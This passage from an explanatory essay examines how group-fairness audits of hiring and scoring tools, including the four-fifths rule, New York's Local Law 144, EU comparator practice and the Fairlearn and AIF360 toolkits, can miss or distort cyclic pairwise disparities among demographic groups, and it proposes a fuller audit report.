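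A labelling error would explain the figures better. When few participants die, an arm's win ratio against another arm of the same size is close to the other arm's number of deaths divided by its own. Win ratios should therefore multiply along a chain. They do for A, B and C, where 1.0005 times 1.0105 is 1.0110 and the published ratio of A over C is 1.0111. The comparisons of D with B and C have almost exactly the expected sizes, but the opposite directions:

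| Comparison | Published result | Result implied by the comparisons with A |
|---|---|---|
| B and D | B ahead, 1.0238 | D ahead, 1.0235 |
| C and D | C ahead, 1.0346 | D ahead, 1.0344 |

Reversing these two directions puts the arms in a consistent order (D, A, B, C) and removes every cycle. The heart-attack figures from the same trial contain a similar mismatch. D leads A by a factor of 1.445 and C leads A by a factor of 1.410, so D should lead C by a factor of about 1.025, but the published table has C leading D by 1.024. The paper also has at least one definite labelling error, because one table lists an arm D for another trial that had only three arms.

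Only the original data, which Demler and Demler report anyone can download, could settle the matter. Until someone repeats the calculation, the trial isn't good evidence that cycles occur in practice. Demler and Demler's mathematical proof that cycles are possible doesn't depend on the trial.

### Looking for cycles among real groups

No published study appears to document a cycle among demographic groups in income, test scores or credit scores. Researchers do calculate win probabilities for such groups, but usually for two at a time. Vaupel, Bergeron-Boucher and Kashnitsky (2021), in *Outsurvival as a measure of the inequality of lifespans between two populations*, give several examples:

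| Comparison | Chance that the group with the lower average comes out ahead | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespans of Black and white Americans, 2017 | 43.9% | 0.12 |
| Lifespans from age 30 of Italian men with lower secondary and university education, 2012 | 43.1% | 0.14 |
| Incomes of American women and men, 2019 | 38.5% | 0.23 |
| Lifespans from age 65 of French men and women, 2018 | 37% | 0.26 |

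These gaps are large enough to measure easily, and three of the four are small enough to be the narrowest gap in a three-group cycle. But each comparison involves only two groups, so none of them can show a cycle. Kallus and Zhou also compare two groups in each of their four datasets.

Real data do contain cycles of another kind. *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (2016) compares countries on several indicators of industrial performance and places one country above another if it does better on a majority of them. These comparisons produce 638 cycles of three countries. Each indicator ranks all the countries, like a voter in Condorcet's paradox, so we can infer little from this result about independent draws from people's scores.

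Cycles among demographic groups are probably uncommon. Test scores often roughly follow a bell curve, as do the logarithms of incomes, and groups with exactly such distributions can't form a cycle. Differences between groups also often resemble a shift of the whole distribution, which also makes cycles less likely. Cycles seem more plausible where one group splits into a high-scoring and a low-scoring part, for example if some of its members are recent migrants and others belong to long-established families.

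The lack of examples is weak evidence that cycles are rare, because few researchers seem to have looked for them. They could look without much difficulty in survey or census records of income, which often include thousands of people from each large ethnic group. That is enough to confirm a cycle with gaps like those in the three-group example. Confirming a cycle with gaps of 0.02 would take about 10,000 people per group for each comparison.

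## What fairness audits of many groups report

Researchers could look for cycles in census records, but employers' existing audits can't reveal them. The main American hiring rule and New York City's rule for automated hiring tools both assign each group a single number and compare it with the highest. This always produces a top group, or a tie for the top, even when pairwise comparisons of the same scores form a cycle.

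### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against discrimination at work in the United States. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted jointly with three other agencies. If $R(g)$ is the selection rate of group $g$, the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest one:

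$$\text{impact ratio}(A) = \frac{R(A)}{\max_g R(g)}$$

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts the group at a disadvantage.

The Guidelines require records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups. The reference group is whichever has the highest selection rate, so nobody has to decide in advance which group is privileged. The reference group can be Asian applicants for one job and white applicants for the next.

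Sampling error makes the lowest ratio look too low when there are many small groups, just as it inflates the maximum pairwise gap. If fourteen groups of 100 people all had a true selection rate of 50%, the highest observed rate would typically be about 59% and the lowest about 41%, a ratio of 0.71. The Guidelines allow for this, so a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, though a ratio above 0.80 may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

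The rule also applies first to the whole hiring process, not to each step. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another pass a scored test, and interviewers then hire a third of those who passed in the first group and half in the second. Both groups have a hiring rate of 20%, so the agencies would usually not examine the test, although its own impact ratio is 0.67. They would then miss any pattern in the test scores, cyclic or not.

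### New York City's median rule

Local Law 144 of 2021 covers employers in New York City that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor check the tool every year and must publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 can still comply.

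The city's rules define the impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects people, the rate is the selection rate, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool only scores people, it is the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Auditors calculate the ratio for the sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the fourteen combinations of the two.

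In the three-group example, the median of the eleven scores is 0.70:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share scoring above 0.70 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Head to head | ahead of b, behind c | ahead of c, behind a | ahead of a, behind b |

The audit ranks c as the worst-off group and a as the best-off, but c beats a in a pairwise comparison. Two of a's members score just above the median, while two of c's three members score just below it, and the rule counts those two the same as someone who scores zero.

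Dividing every share by the highest one doesn't change their order, so the ratios can't form a cycle, even if the scores don't rank the groups consistently.

With so few people, small choices in the definition matter a lot. One member of b scores exactly 0.70, which doesn't count as above the median. If it did, b's ratio would be 0.90 instead of 0.60.

The ratios also depend on who applies. Suppose that three times as many people from group a apply, with the same distribution of scores as before. The median rises to 0.71, and the shares above it are 1/3 for a, 2/5 for b and 1/3 for c. Group b is now the reference, and a and c both have a ratio of 0.83. Although the tool is unchanged, group a has gone from first to joint last, and the lowest ratio has risen from well below four-fifths to above it.

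The city's first draft, in 2022, compared average scores instead. That would have ranked c first, followed by b with a ratio of 0.97 and a with 0.94, the reverse of the order under the median rule. Switching to the median rule was probably an improvement, because a ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. For example, adding 10 to every score would bring all three ratios to at least 0.996.

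Even without a cycle, the ratio of pass rates at the median can differ considerably from the ratio at the employer's real cut-off. For example, two groups of equal size might have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and −0.25. At the combined median, 55% of the first group and 45% of the second pass, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only people who score above 1.5, the rates are 6.7% and 4.0%, a ratio of 0.60.

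### Enforcement in late 2026

The four-fifths rule, which is meant to detect *disparate impact*, seems close to losing its official status. Disparate impact occurs when a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not the employer intended it. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how disparate impact law might apply to hiring tools that use artificial intelligence, but federal policy has since reversed.

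President Trump's Executive Order 14281 rejected disparate-impact liability where any difference in outcomes creates a near-insurmountable presumption of discrimination. According to the Justice Department, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, dated 9 June 2026, helps carry out that order. The opinion concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to likely intent and so pressure employers to make decisions by race. Under the opinion, a gap in outcomes can help show intent, but the plaintiff must prove that a specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

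The opinion didn't repeal the Guidelines, which it describes as still in effect. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the commission planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind their interpretive parts, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, evidently these, went to the White House for review. Even if the commission kept to its timetable, the four-fifths rule would formally remain in effect through December 2026, though federal enforcement based on it looks unlikely.

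Other agencies have gone the same way:

- The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.
- The Education Department now treats school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
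- The government's own personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July, as described in NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 hasn't changed, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, and states can enforce their own laws. According to the National Law Review article, it is unclear whether courts will still find the Guidelines' methods persuasive after the commission withdraws them. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defends disparate impact as one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring systems to account.

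One of the Office of Legal Counsel's complaints is that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group. This is nearly certain if any difference counts as adverse impact, because some group has the lowest rate unless all rates are equal. In a three-group cycle, every group is behind another. But the objection is weaker against the four-fifths rule than against a demand for exact equality, because the rule allows differences of up to a fifth.

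Local Law 144 is a city law with its own definitions, so withdrawing the Guidelines doesn't repeal it. But it takes its list of racial and ethnic categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the makeup of their workforce to the EEOC each year. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). If the form disappears, the city may have to write its own list.

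### Cut-offs and queues

The purpose of the score determines whether c's low impact ratio or its lead over a matters more. If an employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.70, two thirds of a and one third of c get an interview. The members of c with 0.68 and 0.69 gain nothing from outscoring the member of a with 0.61, because all three miss the cut-off. The impact ratio is the right figure in this case, as long as the auditor calculates it at the cut-off the employer uses.

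If a clinic instead uses the scores to order a waiting list and treats all eleven people, a member of c goes before a member of a in five of the nine possible pairs, so an audit that called c half as well off as a would be misleading. But the pairwise result also leaves something out, because all three groups have the same average rank. If the clinic treats people at a steady pace, the average wait is the same for every group.

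The clinic might also run out before it reaches the end of the list. Group a has the lowest rate if the supply covers three patients, group c if it covers five, and group b if it covers eight. An auditor who doesn't know how many patients the supply will cover should therefore report rates for several plausible cut-offs.

Win probabilities matter most when people compete in small numbers. If two applicants compete for one place and the higher score wins, the win probability is the chance of getting the place. With a cycle, members of c do well where most of their rivals come from a and badly where most come from b, so no single ranking of the groups predicts their chances.

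Under the Guidelines, evidence that justifies a test as a pass-or-fail screen may not be enough to justify using it to rank people, if ranking has a greater adverse impact. An employer can't assume that an audit at one cut-off also covers the full ranking of candidates.

### When "close enough" doesn't carry over

Audit rules that use one number per group avoid cycles, but their pass results may not be transitive. Suppose an employer selects 50% of group P, 42% of group Q and 35% of group R. The ratio of Q's rate to P's is 0.84, and the ratio of R's to Q's is 0.83, so both pass the four-fifths test. But the ratio of R's rate to P's is 0.70, which fails.

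There is no cycle here, because P has the highest rate, Q the next highest, and R the lowest. P and Q are close enough to fall within the tolerance, and so are Q and R, but P and R are not. Any rule that permits small differences can produce this result, because small differences add up. With five groups, each selected at exactly 80% of the rate of the one above, the lowest rate is only 41% of the highest.

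The same happens with significance tests. With 100 people in each of these three groups, P and R differ significantly at the 5% level, but P and Q do not, and neither do Q and R.

The four-fifths rule avoids contradictory verdicts by comparing every group with the top one, so Q passes and R fails. But R's result then depends on whether P is in the audit. If nobody from P had applied, R would have passed with the same selection rate. In New York, the auditor may leave any category that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, and leaving out a tiny group with a high selection rate can turn other groups' failing ratios into passing ones.

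The two problems can also occur together. Suppose an auditor tolerates pairwise gaps of up to 0.10. In the three-group example, groups a and b pass with a gap of 0.067, and b and c also pass, but c and a fail with a gap of 0.111. If the auditor raises the tolerance to 0.12, every pair passes, but the directions of the gaps still form a cycle.

With a tolerance of 0.236, an audit would find no three-group cycle among the leads that exceed the tolerance, because the smallest gap in such a cycle cannot exceed 0.236. But the audit would also ignore a disparity in which one group outscores another in 61% of pairs.

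### Choosing a comparator in EU law

European Union law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) shows that courts decide case by case which group is disadvantaged, which group to compare it with, and how large a disparity has to be. The courts avoid strict thresholds because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the kind of harm, whether it affects a minority, and the history of injustice in the country.

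Wachter and colleagues see this flexibility as deliberate and useful, but it has also produced contradictory tests. They warn that companies could choose whichever fairness measure suits them best.

In a cycle, the outcome of a claim would depend on which group the claimant's group is compared with. In the three-group example, a claimant from a could point to c, one from b could point to a, and one from c could point to b, and each would be right that the other group is ahead. The employer could reply, also correctly, that the claimant's own group is ahead of the third group. A court that compared the claimant's group with everyone else would find exact parity in all three cases. The scores don't show which comparison is correct, so the court would need a reason from outside the statistics, such as who competes with whom for the same jobs.

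Splitting groups into subgroups raises a similar difficulty. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a pension rule that didn't discriminate by age or sexual orientation alone couldn't discriminate through their combined effect. On that reasoning, a Black woman would struggle to bring a claim in Ghosh and colleagues' example, where no Black woman passes but pass rates are equal when compared by race alone or by sex alone.

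Wachter and colleagues propose *conditional demographic disparity* as a common starting point for the evidence. Within each set of comparable applicants, such as those for the same job, the auditor checks whether a group makes up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people accepted. The measure is meant to inform the judge's decision, not replace it.

In the three-group example, with a cut-off just above 0.70, five people are accepted and six rejected:

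| | Share of accepted | Share of rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 17% | −23 points |
| b | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| c | 20% | 33% | +13 points |

This measure needs no comparator group, so an auditor can't pick a convenient one. But the size of the difference depends heavily on the group's size. If an employer accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants and rejects all ten members of a tiny group, that group makes up 2% of those rejected and none of those accepted, a difference of 2 points. In the same pool, a group of 500 with an acceptance rate of 49%, against 51% for everyone else, also has a difference of 2 points. For an auditor comparing many groups, the measure is therefore useful for finding the direction of a disparity, but not for deciding which group has the largest.

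### What the software reports

Auditors often rely on free software. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 as the two most popular toolkits that work with standard machine-learning software, and presents a third toolkit. All three mainly deal with yes-or-no decisions, so they usually output rates rather than a table of win probabilities.

Fairlearn lists the rate for each group and can summarize the rates as the highest minus the lowest, or the lowest divided by the highest. For the three-group example with a cut-off just above 0.70, it would give a difference of 0.33 and a ratio of 0.50.

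AIF360's standard measures compare a "privileged" side with an "unprivileged" one, so an auditor with three groups has to merge two of them. The ratio of the two sides' selection rates depends on which group the auditor labels privileged. If it is a, the other two groups together have a selection rate 0.56 times a's. The ratio is 1.25 if the privileged group is b and 1.50 if it is c. An auditor who chose c would conclude that the unprivileged groups were doing better.

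Delaney and colleagues recommend looking at each group's results rather than summary measures of fairness, because the group results show direct harms such as a low selection rate. This is good advice for cut-offs, but even a complete list of rates doesn't show how the groups compare head to head.

Their tests also show how merging groups can affect the result. They adjusted a model on the Adult income data to equalise selection rates across five racial groups, then repeatedly merged the smallest group into "Other". The difference in selection rates that remained after using Fairlearn fell from 3.8 points with five groups to 0.2 with two. Part of this fall may be real, since fewer groups are easier to equalise, but the two-group figure doesn't measure gaps inside the merged group.

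Another test shows why auditors need new data. After Fairlearn adjusted a decision tree, the share of qualified people it correctly identified was the same for each group in the training data. On new data, the shares differed by 8.8 percentage points. OxonFair, which makes its adjustment on data held back from training, left a difference of 1.1 points.

### A fuller report

An audit of a score that ranks people could report four things without becoming much longer. The auditor should settle the list of groups beforehand, including any combinations, and test the score on data that was not used to build or adjust it.

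**The signed gap for every pair, with an interval.** If the three-group example described the scores of 1,000 people in each group, the table would look like this, with each row showing the lead of one group over the others and its 95% interval:

| Lead of... | over a | over b | over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.067 (0.009 to 0.124) | −0.111 (−0.166 to −0.056) |
| b | −0.067 (−0.124 to −0.009) | – | 0.067 (0.009 to 0.124) |
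| c | 0.111 (0.056 to 0.166) | −0.067 (−0.124 to −0.009) | – |

Half of the table repeats the other half with the signs reversed, but showing both halves lets readers see each group's position by reading across its row. With many groups, the auditor should widen the intervals to account for the number of pairs. If the score predicts a known outcome, a second table can give the xAUC disparities.

A computer can instantly check every set of three groups for a cycle, even the 364 sets formed by the fourteen combinations in a New York audit. Here the intervals for all three leads lie above zero, so the auditor can report the cycle as established.

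An audit can report the maximum pairwise gap and name the pair, as in "The largest gap is 0.111, in favour of c over a". This takes only a few more words than the number alone.

Fairness audits report selection rates at the cut-offs in use. For a cut-off just above 0.70, the rates are 67% for group a, 40% for group b and 33% for group c, with a as the reference group. If the employer uses different cut-offs for different jobs, the auditor should give the rates at each one, along with the number of people in each group and the name of any group left out.

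Employers have a strong reason not to publish a detailed table of gaps, because it could help someone sue them. The National Law Review article advises them to keep collecting and analysing the data, but through lawyers so that the results stay confidential. Unless a law requires publication, as New York's does for impact ratios, employers would probably keep most such tables private.
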